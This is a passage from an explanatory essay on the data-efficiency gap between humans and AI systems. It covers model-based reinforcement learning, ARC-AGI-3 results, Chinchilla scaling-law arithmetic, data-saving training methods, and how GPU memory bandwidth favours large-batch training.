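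EMPA had two large advantages. Its input was a list of objects and their positions, so it never had to find objects in an image. It also represented its guesses in the same language the games were written in, which guaranteed that the rules would be easy to express. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work in a world that fits its assumptions less closely.

One commenter on the LessWrong essay dismisses EMPA as evidence about deep learning because it does not learn with a neural network. Another replies that EMPA shows how much of human efficiency can come from priors, since a known learning method matched people once it had good ones. EMPA does show that suitable priors are sufficient for fast learning in these games, but people might still combine priors with a better learning algorithm.

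Neither experiment shows where human priors come from. Dubey and colleagues point out that the most useful ones in their game appear earliest in life: infants expect objects to hold together by about two months, group things by similarity at three to five months, and recognise individual objects quickly only at 18 to 24 months. That order is consistent with priors being either inherited or learned very early. If people learn most of their priors, comparisons with machines should include the years of experience that went into learning them.

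### Learning a model and practising inside it

EMPA uses a form of model-based reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to predict the game and practises against its own predictions. AlphaStar was model-free, meaning it changed its play only in response to games that it or its opponents had played. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) argues that people must use a model for at least some of what they do, and gives the Atari game Frostbite as an example. A competent player given a new goal can change tactics with little or no further practice, which is easier for someone who knows how the game works than for someone who has only learned which moves score points.

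Neural networks can learn such a model from the screen. The procedure is a loop:

1. The program plays for a while and stores what it saw, what it did and what reward followed.
2. It trains a network to predict the next situation and reward from the current situation and an action.
3. From a stored or current situation, it tries out several actions inside that network and estimates how each would turn out.
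4. It adjusts its policy, the part that chooses actions, towards the ones that turned out best.
5. It plays again with the improved policy, and the new experience corrects the model.

*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents one of the most sample-efficient programs of this kind. The program compresses the screen into a short list of numbers and predicts how those numbers will change, which takes less computation than predicting every pixel. At each decision it samples some actions, simulates them, and runs more simulations of the most promising ones. It also searches old experience again with its latest model, so it can learn from the same real event several times. Early in training, when the model is still poor, the program relies more on the rewards it actually received.

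The standard test, Atari 100k, allows 100,000 decisions in each of 26 games, or about two hours of play. Scores are on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player's result:

normalised score = (program − random) ÷ (human − random)

EfficientZero V2 had a mean human-normalized score of 2.428 and a median of 1.286, and beat the human score in 15 games. The mean is high partly because of Breakout and Demon Attack, where its margin over random play was about 14 and 12 times the human's. In Pong, which researchers have also tested on cultures of living neurons, it scored 20.8 and the human player scored 14.6.

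Its failures are just as large. In Private Eye, a detective game with rare rewards, it scored 99.8 against the human 69,571. In Freeway, a game about a chicken crossing a road, it scored 0 against 29.6. According to the LessWrong essay, there are nine games in which the human score beat every program that Wang and colleagues compared. Most of these need long exploration before any reward arrives, and a model learned from experience is little help until the program has found something worth predicting. People also need much less than two hours to become competent at many such games, only a few minutes according to Tsividis and colleagues.

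Minecraft players dig and build in a randomly generated world. Finding a diamond requires a long series of tasks, from gathering wood to making an iron pickaxe. A program called DreamerV3 learned to find diamonds from scratch within 100 million steps, according to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). At Minecraft's usual 20 steps a second, that is about 1,400 hours of play.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes a program, Dreamer 4, that trained without any live practice and played the real game only when the researchers tested it. Dreamer 4 first learned to predict video from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. It then learned to copy the players' actions on 20 tasks and to predict when a task would succeed. Finally, it practised inside its own predicted video, favouring actions that led to more predicted reward.

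Dreamer 4 obtained an iron pickaxe in 29% of 1,000 hour-long attempts and a diamond in 0.7%. An experienced person needs about 20 minutes to find a diamond. Someone playing 16 hours a day would need more than five months to match the length of the recordings Dreamer 4 learned from, so it is still far less efficient than people at this task. But it outperformed an earlier program that had learned from 270,000 hours of video.

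The program also needed little data on the players' mouse and keyboard actions. When Hafner and colleagues supplied these for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, it learned the effects of actions almost as well as with all of them, reaching 85% of the full benefit on one measure of prediction quality and 100% on another. It learned about Minecraft mostly from the video. People may benefit similarly from years of watching the physical world before they learn to drive, though the experiment did not test this.

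### Whether imagined play counts as data

These programs look efficient partly because the usual count includes only real interactions. Byrnes objects to using this count to compare them with people. He argues that even if AlphaZero had needed only 100 of its 40 million games to learn the rules and could have played the rest "in its head", the 40 million would still be an important fact about how it learns. Playing chess in the mind takes a person's attention away from new input, just as replaying a memory does.

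The opposing view is that people may do a lot of such practice without noticing. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* suggests that the brain may use its model to train faster habits during dreams or quiet rest. A commenter on the LessWrong essay proposes that most mental simulation is unconscious and runs orders of magnitude faster than real events. Byrnes finds that implausible, and neither offers a measurement.

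Whether to count imagined attempts as well as real ones depends on the purpose of the count. A company training a robot wants few real attempts, because they are slow and break things, while imagined ones use only computing. Someone asking whether the brain has a better learning algorithm needs both numbers. On simulated control tasks, for example, EfficientZero V2 and a rival program get similar average scores from the same amount of real experience, but EfficientZero V2 predicts 32 future situations for each decision and the rival predicts 9,216. Imagined play is therefore another way to use more computing in place of more data.

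### ARC-AGI-3

The programs described so far learned by changing their weights. Large language models can now learn an unfamiliar game through in-context learning, which leaves their weights unchanged, and a benchmark released in March 2026 measures how quickly they do it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) states that the benchmark aims to formally compare how efficiently people and AI learn, using the number of actions each takes.

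Each ARC-AGI-3 game is a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells with no instructions. The player has to find out which part of the grid they control, what the actions do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine the same rules in harder ways. *Schema* (2026) lists 25 public games with 183 levels in total, and 110 more that the organisers withhold for testing. A player who gets stuck can restart a level, but the restart counts as an action (*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, 2026).

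For each level it completes, a program scores

S = (h ÷ a)², up to a maximum of 115%

where a is the program's number of actions and h is a human baseline from people playing for the first time. The benchmark's own report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gives the example of a level that takes a person 10 actions and a program 100. The program scores (10/100)², or 1%. With twice the human number of actions it would score 25%. Exploration counts as well as execution, so a program cannot gain by trying everything first.

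In March 2026, people could solve every game in ARC-AGI-3, while the leading models scored under 1%. Part of the models' weakness was due to limited memory. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official setup. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this setup discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score tripled, with the same weights, when the model kept its reasoning and summarised older material once the record grew long.

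ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, now reports results from two setups. The standard setup carries forward only the notes a model saves. The adapted setup also preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long histories. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize published in September, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one. The model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

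In November GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, using the adapted setup. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, so the difference between the setups shrank from 37.2 points to 29.7. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these ARC Prize results in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026), Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

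The data gap after pretraining has closed for games of this kind. A network trained by backpropagation on conventional chips can work out unfamiliar rules in about as few actions as a person, or fewer. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand, which it came up with after general training. EMPA also represented games as rules, but Tsividis and colleagues had to supply the language for writing them.

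The score measures learning that builds on extensive earlier learning. The model has trained on trillions of tokens and then on reinforcement learning tasks, with up to thousands of attempts at each, while a person has a couple of decades of life experience. Chollet's definition of intelligence would account for both histories, but the ARC-AGI-3 score does not include either. The score also ignores computation between actions. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that a program may compute for any length of time before each move, so it can simulate play without penalty.

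A game also ends before the model has to learn very much. What it learns has to fit in its notes and input window, so the results are weak evidence about skills that take a person months. Patel argues that models still need a lot of expert help with such skills even after pretraining, because developers hire hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for each new skill, whereas a trained programmer can learn a new language without a hundred professors. Patel's comparison is about learning in the weights, so it is compatible with fast learning in context.

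### What evolution could have supplied

If pretraining makes a network a fast learner, evolution may have done the same for people. On this view, a newborn is already a pretrained model, and the words a child hears, up to 100 million by age 12, should be compared with the smaller dataset used to adapt a model after pretraining.

Patel's main objection is that the genome is too small to hold the result. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, while the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes. The true figure is smaller still. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, and each is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to record:

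3 billion × 2 bits = 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes

The brain has at least 100 trillion synapses, so recording one bit about each would take at least 12.5 terabytes. That is nearly 17,000 times the capacity of the genome, and only part of the genome concerns the brain. The genome therefore cannot store a person's connections one by one, as a file stores a model's weights.

It could still have stored powerful priors, because a short description can shape a very large network. The convolutional design that helped Dubey and colleagues' program recognise similar things takes a few lines of code, however many weights the network has. EMPA's assumptions about objects and contact are also compact. Genes that specify how brain regions connect and which signals reach them could have a comparable effect, and the brain would learn the rest from experience.

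Patel suggests that evolution found good settings for learning and good loss functions, the measures of error that learning is meant to reduce. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, whom he interviewed, thinks the loss functions matter more. The LessWrong essay discusses a version of this idea in which genes supply drives such as hunger, pain, curiosity and an interest in other people. These drives act as reward functions, which define what is worth pursuing and so affect what data a learner collects.

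The best evidence for this comes from work on curiosity. Dubey and colleagues had to use a program that rewarded itself for reaching situations it could not predict, because a standard program that relied on the game's only reward had come nowhere near finishing after 10 million steps. The essay also cites Agent57, a program that received rewards for novelty too and beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in a larger Atari collection, including Montezuma's Revenge, a game of keys and ladders at which such programs had long failed. Agent57 did not have to work within the two-hour limit of Atari 100k, so its result shows that curiosity can make a hard game learnable but not how much data it saves.

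According to the essay, Byrnes doubts that reward functions explain much of the gap and expects the main difference to be a form of model-based learning that nobody has yet discovered. Either way, the proposed ingredients are designs and rules that a programmer could write for an ordinary computer once they were known. Finding them may take a long search, since evolution took hundreds of millions of years, with each animal's life as a single trial.

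## Training a language model when text is scarce and computing is not

Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the amount of computing used to pretrain language models grows fourfold a year, while the text on the web grows by 3%. If extra computing could replace most of the missing text, closing the data gap would be largely a question of cost, and any cheaper hardware would help.

### An infinitely large network

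The Chinchilla scaling law gives one estimate of how far a bigger network can make up for less data. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion weights, on 5 to 500 billion tokens each. They fitted a formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a model's average prediction error per token. N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of tokens it trained on. E is the error that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra error from a network that is too small, and B/D^β is the extra error from too little text. The constants A and B set the scale of these two errors, and the exponents α and β set how quickly each shrinks as N and D grow.

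Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the original fit was wrong because the fitting program had stopped too early. They recovered 240 of the results from a published chart, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot, and fitted the formula again:

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per weight. According to the corrected formula, about 0.08 of its error came from limited size and 0.08 from limited data, on top of the 1.82 that neither a larger network nor more text would remove. An infinitely large network would have no size error, so it could train on less text, with a data error of 0.16, and still match Chinchilla.

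The general calculation starts from a compute-optimal model, one that divides a fixed amount of computing between N and D in the best way. Training computation is proportional to N × D, so a 1% larger network has to train on about 1% less text. At the best division, that exchange neither raises nor lowers the loss:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The size error is therefore β/α times the data error. If N now grows without limit, the size error disappears, and a smaller dataset D′ gives the same loss when

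B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

Solving for the ratio of the two datasets gives the data saved:

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

| Fit | α | β | Data saved by infinite size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1 times |
| Fit to 217 smaller training runs, 2026 | 0.351 | 0.459 | 6.2 times |

The last row uses exponents from *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026). Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.02 for each of their exponents, and changing both by that amount gives savings between 6.4 and 8.0. Patel gives a figure of about ten in *The data black hole at the center of AI*.

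Many models in use, however, are far from compute-optimal. The best ratio is about 20 tokens per weight, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that this holds under three ways of counting the weights. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, write that developers train frontier models on up to 100 times the optimal amount of data because a smaller model costs less to run. By the corrected formula, an infinitely large network could match a model that far from the optimum with about 1/180 of the text, a much larger saving than for a compute-optimal model. Part of the data gap therefore comes from a commercial preference for small models, but a 180-fold saving is still far smaller than the 110,000-fold gap between Llama 3 and a 12-year-old.

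These figures apply only to learners like Hoffmann and colleagues' models, which were all transformers that predicted the next token. The formula also assumes a single pass through fresh text. A learner with a different architecture or objective would have its own constants. With β at 0.366, halving the data error takes between six and seven times as much text. With β at 1, it would take only twice as much, and the advantage would grow with each halving. Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve.

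Even for ordinary transformers, the calculation uses the formula in the range where it fits worst. Besiroglu and colleagues left five models out of their main fit because these had losses up to 70% higher than models trained with similar computing. The five had the fewest tokens per weight, less than 0.4 each, and a very large network trained on little text would have even fewer.

### More passes and more networks

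Kim and colleagues looked for the lowest loss that models trained on their 200 million tokens of web text could reach on unseen text, regardless of how much computing the training took.

The obvious method is to train on the same text repeatedly. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found that up to four passes lowered the loss almost as much as training on an equal number of fresh tokens. Researchers have since adapted scaling laws to give repeated tokens less weight. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), for example, counts each repeated or otherwise derived token as a fraction of a fresh one. Its formula then classifies training runs by whether computing, data or model size limits them.

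In Kim and colleagues' tests, a model with 300 million weights began to overfit after too many passes over its training text, learning peculiarities of that text that did not carry over to new text. Larger networks overfitted too. With standard settings, a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million, even after the researchers had chosen the best number of passes for each. The Chinchilla formula cannot describe this, because in it a larger N always lowers the loss.

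The remedy was much stronger weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each update and so discourages the network from relying on accidental details. The best value for the larger models was about 30 times the usual one. With it, loss fell steadily as the models grew, following

L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is in billions of weights. By this formula, the 1.4-billion-weight model was already within 0.04 of the 3.43 that an infinitely large one would reach. With so little text, making a single network larger soon stops helping.

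Training several networks separately and averaging their scores for each possible next token worked better. Each network started from different random weights and saw the text in a different order. Together, three networks of 300 million weights each did better than the estimated limit for a single network of any size. Kim and colleagues cite a theoretical explanation that when several features of the data each predict well, one network tends to learn only one of them, while separate networks may learn different ones.

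| Method, with 200 million tokens | Estimated loss with unlimited computing |
|---|---|
| One network of growing size, strong weight decay | 3.43 |
| Growing number of 300-million-weight networks | 3.34 |
| The same, with more passes and less weight decay for each network | 3.27 |

Increasing both the number and the size of the networks gave the best result, which is the source of the 5.17-fold data saving mentioned earlier. The standard recipe in that comparison could also use unlimited computing and repeat its data, so the saving over a single pass through the data should be larger. All these limits are extrapolations. The limit for a single network is extrapolated from only four model sizes, though it changed by at most 0.02 when the researchers repeated the runs with different random starts.

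Developers don't have to run all these networks after training. Kim and colleagues used distillation, training a single network of 300 million weights to imitate the outputs of eight networks. The single network kept 83% of the group's advantage. Most of the extra computing is therefore needed only during training.

The gains carried over to other tests. On three sets of simple science and common-sense questions, the best group of networks scored 9% higher on average than the best conventionally trained model. The researchers also continued training an existing model on mathematical text. Using several networks and repeated passes over 4 billion tokens gave better results than standard training on all 73 billion, which the researchers describe as a 17.5-fold improvement in data efficiency. The model had already learned from a large corpus, so this figure applies to later specialised training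 and cannot be added to the savings in pretraining.

The estimated limits also show how quickly cheaper computing stops helping a given method. An analog chip that made arithmetic a thousand times cheaper could bring a developer close to 3.27 with the third method in the table, but going lower would take a different method.

### The size of a brain and of a car's computer

Some researchers think people learn from less data than language models because the brain is so large. It has an estimated 100 to 150 trillion synapses. Patel estimates that current frontier models have about 5 trillion weights, and an outside estimate for one of the largest, Anthropic's Claude Mythos, is 10 trillion. If each synapse counts as one weight, the brain is 10 to 30 times as large as these models.

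Supporters of this view argue that evolution faced a different constraint from AI companies, because an animal's lifespan limits how much experience it can have, while a larger brain requires only more energy. Evolution would therefore favour a very large network trained on little data, even though that is a poor use of computing by the Chinchilla standard.

Under the scaling law, a model's size has a modest effect on how much data it needs. Starting from a compute-optimal model and using the 2024 exponents, a network 10 times as large needs 3.5 times less data for the same loss, and one 30 times as large needs 4.5 times less. Nobody knows how many weights it takes to match one synapse. Beniaguev and colleagues (2021) needed an artificial network of five to eight layers to reproduce the behaviour of one detailed simulated neuron, so the number could be well above one. Byrnes replies that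 much of this biological detail may do no useful computing, just as an engineer needs many numbers to describe a transistor that acts only as a switch. This disagreement matters little under the Chinchilla law, because even an infinitely large network would need only about seven times less data.

The size explanation therefore holds only if the law breaks down for networks with far more weights than data, or if the brain's learning method benefits more from size. Kim and colleagues give some support to the second idea. With strong weight decay, the size error in their models shrank with an exponent of 1.02, compared with 0.34 in the Chinchilla fit, so additional weights helped sooner. But their largest model had only seven weights per training token. A brain with 100 trillion synapses and 200 million tokens of language has 500,000 synapses per token, though most of them deal with things other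 than language.

Byrnes thinks the size explanation is coherent but wrong. He argues that brains learn continually and that the small circuits repeated across the cortex look nothing like the layers of a transformer. If so, increasing N in a formula fitted to transformers provides little evidence about people, whether for or against the size explanation.

Self-driving cars are the opposite case. Companies use large amounts of data to train a small network, because the network that steers has to fit in the car. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, which could hold about 32 billion weights at four bits each if it held nothing else. A human driver has more than 3,000 times as many synapses. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised driving software, and Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles on public roads without a driver. Both companies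 also train their systems inside learned simulations, so a lack of simulated practice cannot explain why they need so much data.

More data can compensate for a small network only up to a point. Under the 2024 fit, a network half the compute-optimal size needs 2.5 times as much data to reach the same loss, and a network a fifth of the size needs about 70 times as much. Below roughly a seventh of the compute-optimal size, no amount of data is enough, because the error from size alone is above the target. If driving follows a similar law, part of the billions of miles may be needed because the on-board computer is small, and better hardware in the car would reduce the data needed. The Chinchilla experiments used only text, so they do not show whether driving follows such a law or what its exponents would be.

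Distillation weakens this argument. A company could train a much larger network in a data centre, where memory is less of a constraint, and then train the car's network to imitate it. If network size were the main reason for the data gap in driving, the large network should need far fewer miles, and the small one should keep some of that advantage, as happened with Kim and colleagues' text models. Researchers could test the size explanation by training driving networks of very different sizes on the same recorded miles and comparing how quickly they improve.

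### Making new training data

Computing can also produce additional examples. A 2025 method called synthetic bootstrapped pretraining creates new documents from an existing corpus:

1. A search program finds pairs of documents in the corpus that are about similar things.
2. A language model learns to write the second document of each pair when given the first.
3. That model writes new documents based on the whole corpus.
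4. A second model trains on the original and the new documents together.

In ordinary pretraining, a model learns how words within a document relate to one another, but it gets no signal that two documents express the same idea. To write one document from another, the first model must infer what they have in common. The new documents may present the same subject from a different angle or in a different genre.

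The method's developers tested it on models with 3 and 6 billion weights, trained on up to a trillion tokens. These models did better than models trained for the same number of tokens on repetitions of the original text. On question-answering tests, the method captured up to about 60% of the improvement that came from 20 times as much unique text. Test scores do not rise in proportion to the data, so this does not amount to a twelvefold data saving. The method also relied on a separate, already trained network to find similar documents, so it drew on some text beyond the corpus.

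Another approach uses no text in the first stage of training. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on patterns from cellular automata, which are grids of cells in which a fixed rule updates each cell according to its neighbours. Every pattern came from a different random rule, so to predict how one continued, the model had to infer the rule from the earlier part and apply it. The researchers used a file-compression program to judge the patterns' complexity and removed those that were too simple or too chaotic.

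After 160 million tokens of these patterns, the model trained normally on web text, mathematics or computer code. It learned 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than a model that started from random weights, and its final perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) was up to 6% lower. Training first on the patterns also worked better than training first on 1.6 billion tokens of web text. Most of the gain vanished when the researchers reset the attention layers, the parts of a transformer that relate each token to earlier ones. This suggests the model had learned a general way of using context.

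In *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026) tried more kinds of preparation on a smaller scale. They trained GPT-2-style models first on artificial grammars, cellular automata, piano music, protein sequences or random numbers, then on the BabyLM corpus of English, Dutch and Chinese. Music, grammars and the simpler automata lowered the loss most. With the best of them, a model needed about 60% of the baseline's tokens to reach the baseline's final loss, even counting the tokens used for preparation.

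They also measured how far the weights moved during language training. The weights of models first trained on music or grammars changed less than those of models that started from random weights, and across the kinds of preparation, smaller changes were associated with lower loss. This fits the idea that preparation moves the weights closer to the values they reach after language training. Training first on random numbers also lowered the loss slightly, although they contain no structure to learn, so some of the benefit may come simply from having trained before.

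The improvement in predicting tokens did not reliably carry over to other tasks. Training first on any kind of non-language data made no significant difference to the average score on the BabyLM tests of grammar, reading and knowledge. Training first on English Wikipedia did improve the English and Dutch results, and it lowered the loss far more than any of the symbolic data did. Veitsman and colleagues conclude that other data can partly replace language in training a model to predict tokens, but that additional language is more efficient.

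This contrasts with Lee and colleagues' finding that training on automata worked better than training on ten times as much web text. The experiments differ in several ways. Lee and colleagues used two-dimensional automata, while Veitsman and colleagues used single rows of cells and trained on three languages at once. It is unclear how general the larger benefit is until someone tests both kinds of preparation with the same models and text. In both experiments the saving is less than twofold, which is small compared with the data gap for language. An inherited prior for handling sequences could well help a child, but these priors explain very little of that gap.

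### Predicting meanings instead of tokens

All the models so far learned by predicting tokens. Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026), in *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*, argue that this objective is a major reason for the data gap. They study an alternative, latent prediction, in which a network predicts its own internal summary, or latent representation, of a hidden part of the input. Systems such as data2vec already work this way.

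Korchinski and colleagues use an artificial language whose sentences have a hidden tree structure. A sentence starts as one abstract symbol. A rule replaces that symbol with a short sequence of less abstract ones, further rules replace each of those, and so on down to the visible tokens. Every symbol has m possible replacements, which are perfect synonyms because swapping one for another changes nothing else in the sentence.

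To learn the language, a network has to identify which sequences are synonyms. Synonyms appear in the same surroundings, so the network can group them by comparing what occurs nearby. This gets harder at each higher level for a network that predicts tokens, because it has to detect how an abstract group relates to individual visible tokens. Each rule in between offers m ways of expressing the same thing, which weakens that relationship, so each additional level multiplies the number of examples needed by m.

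A network that predicts latents avoids this. Once it has grouped the sequences at one level, it replaces them with group labels and predicts labels from neighbouring labels. The next level is then no harder than the first. For a tree with d levels and v symbols at each level, the number of example sentences needed grows as

Predicting tokens: v × m^(d+1)

Predicting latents: v × m³

These formulas leave out constants and logarithmic factors. If v and m are both 8 and the tree has five levels, the first formula gives about 2.1 million and the second gives 4,096. With ten levels, the first rises to about 69 billion and the second does not change.

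Korchinski and colleagues prove the second result for a step-by-step clustering procedure. In their experiments, the number of sentences needed grew as m to the power of 3.1 for that procedure and 2.9 for a neural network trained by gradient descent, both close to the predicted 3. They also find that data2vec achieves the same scaling without a separate module for each level, because its internal representations become more abstract as it learns.

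If natural language behaved like this, a learner trained with latent prediction would have a different scaling curve, and the infinite-size limit would not apply to it. But the artificial language is simpler than real ones. All its sentences have the same tree shape, and each valid sequence has exactly one possible meaning at the level above, whereas real words and phrases are often ambiguous. Its synonyms are also interchangeable everywhere, which is rarely true of real synonyms. The theory shows that changing the objective can save an enormous amount of data when the hidden structure is this regular, but not how much it would save on ordinary text.

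Korchinski and colleagues relate latent prediction to predictive coding, the theory that the cortex predicts its own future activity. If the brain learns this way, its objective may explain some of its sample efficiency. Their network learned the artificial language by gradient descent, so this objective does not require brainlike hardware.

### The fall in pretraining loss in 2026

Leading developers have recently made rapid progress in pretraining. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) records the loss of OpenAI's models before their later stages of training. OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of the training data. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that this loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, averaged over all tokens.

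*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists OpenAI's loss figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. A model with a loss of 0.91 typically gives the correct token a probability of 40%, and one with a loss of 0.76 gives it 47%. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results for OpenAI's released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or seven times as fast.

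Those losses do not show whether the newer models needed less data. In the scaling law, a larger network or more text lowers the loss, and so does a better method that changes the constants. OpenAI's chart plots loss against the date, and Raschka would like to see it plotted against training computation. That would show how efficiently the models use computing, but measuring sample efficiency would also require the number of training tokens. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded with Anthropic's own curve of loss against time, which also falls.

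The composition of the training data also matters. A developer who adds more code to a corpus will probably get a model that predicts code better, even if it learns no more from each example. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens. He reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

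In *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on LessWrong, gw (2026) attributes the acceleration to delayed progress, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, along with much more computing. Mowshowitz supports part of this account, noting that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, which OpenAI had released nearly three years earlier. If gw is right, better methods and larger training runs both contributed to the acceleration, but how much each contributed cannot be determined from the published losses.

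Patel and Han used experiments to separate progress in training recipes from progress in data, though with much smaller models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a publicly available training recipe and a public text corpus, then trained models on different combinations, so a 2019 recipe could be paired with a 2025 corpus or the reverse. They compared the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions because loss is hard to compare between models trained on different corpora.

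At the largest training size, better data reduced the computing needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two improvements were mostly independent. The 2019 corpus contained about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit. The 2025 corpus drew on far more of the web, and a trained filter selected the useful pages.

These are savings in computing, so they overstate the savings in text. If a developer keeps the number of tokens per weight constant, a twelvefold cut in computing divides both the size of the network and the amount of training data by the square root of 12, or about 3.5. The 3.7-fold gain from better models would then save about half the tokens. Patel and Han warn that careful selection of text may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from poorer text too. They also think newer model designs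 were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that their small experiments could not measure.

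## Graphics processors and learning in large batches

The data-saving methods in the previous section all ran on ordinary hardware. Some researchers still suspect that hardware causes much of the data gap, because today's chips are fastest when they process many examples together. On this view, training in large batches wastes data, and because of the chips, researchers have also turned away from algorithms that would need less data.

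### The cost of fetching a weight

Engineers call the narrow connection between a computer's memory and its processor the von Neumann bottleneck, after the mathematician who described this layout in 1945. How much it slows a program depends on the program's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs for each byte it fetches. For each token, the processor multiplies once by a weight and adds the product to a running total, which makes two operations:

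operations per byte = 2 × tokens ÷ bytes per weight

A weight usually takes up two bytes in training, so a single token gives one operation per byte.

NVIDIA lists the H100's memory speed as 3.35 terabytes a second and its arithmetic speed on two-byte numbers as 1,979 trillion operations a second. The arithmetic figure assumes half the weights are zeros in a regular pattern, which the chip can skip. For an ordinary network the speed is about 990 trillion, or 295 operations for every byte fetched. The chip is therefore fully busy only when it uses each fetched weight for about 295 tokens. With one token, it does about 0.3% of the arithmetic it could.

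For example, a network of 30 billion weights fills 60 gigabytes. Fetching it takes 18 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes 0.06 milliseconds, so processing 295 tokens together takes hardly any longer than processing one.

Rubin, NVIDIA's 2026 chip, has nearly six times the memory speed of the H100 and about four times its arithmetic speed on two-byte numbers, so it needs fewer tokens per fetch in that format. But most of its extra arithmetic speed is for shorter numbers, and with those it needs more tokens per fetch than the H100 did.

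| Chip and size of each weight | Operations possible per byte fetched | Tokens needed per fetch |
|---|---|---|
| H100, two bytes | 295 | 295 |
| H100, one byte | 591 | 295 |
| Rubin, two bytes | 208 | 208 |
| Rubin, one byte | 911 | 456 |
| Rubin, half a byte | 1,823 | 456 |

### What these chips make cheap

Training adds a backward pass and a weight update, but the number of tokens needed per chip stays similar. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (Marek, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) puts it at several hundred or more. One long passage of text can supply them, because a transformer processes all the tokens of a passage at once during training. Very large batches come from using many chips. According to *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026), Llama 3 was trained on 16 million tokens at a time across 16,000 H100s, or about 1,000 tokens per chip.

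A learner that acts and waits for the result cannot fill a chip in this way, because its next input depends on what it has just done. A language model writing a reply has the same problem, since it must produce each token before starting the next. The usual solution is to run hundreds of copies that share one set of weights, which rules out Hinton's proposal that each copy learn separately. In-memory computing would avoid fetching the weights from memory.

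The chips also work most efficiently on large, dense matrices, because multiplying two of them uses each fetched number many times. A dot product, which multiplies two lists of numbers pair by pair, uses each number once. *All About Rooflines* calculates that it does only half an operation per byte, however long the lists are. The shape of a matrix also affects efficiency. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* explains that Google's TPU chips multiply in grids of 256 by 256, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B model uses blocks 64 numbers wide, so a TPU fills the remaining space with zeros and uses time and power multiplying them.

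### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker argues that such preferences have often decided which research ideas succeed. An idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Hooker's main example is deep learning. By 1989 researchers had trained convolutional networks with backpropagation, but the field took about three decades to accept deep networks as promising. Hooker blames the processors of the time, which ran instructions one at a time and ran short of memory bandwidth when multiplying matrices. In the 2000s researchers began using GPUs, chips designed for graphics and games. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 conventional processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another team solved the same task with two cores and four GPUs. Companies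 and laboratories had built special chips for neural networks much earlier, including an analog one in 1991, but without a mass market they could not afford to keep improving them.

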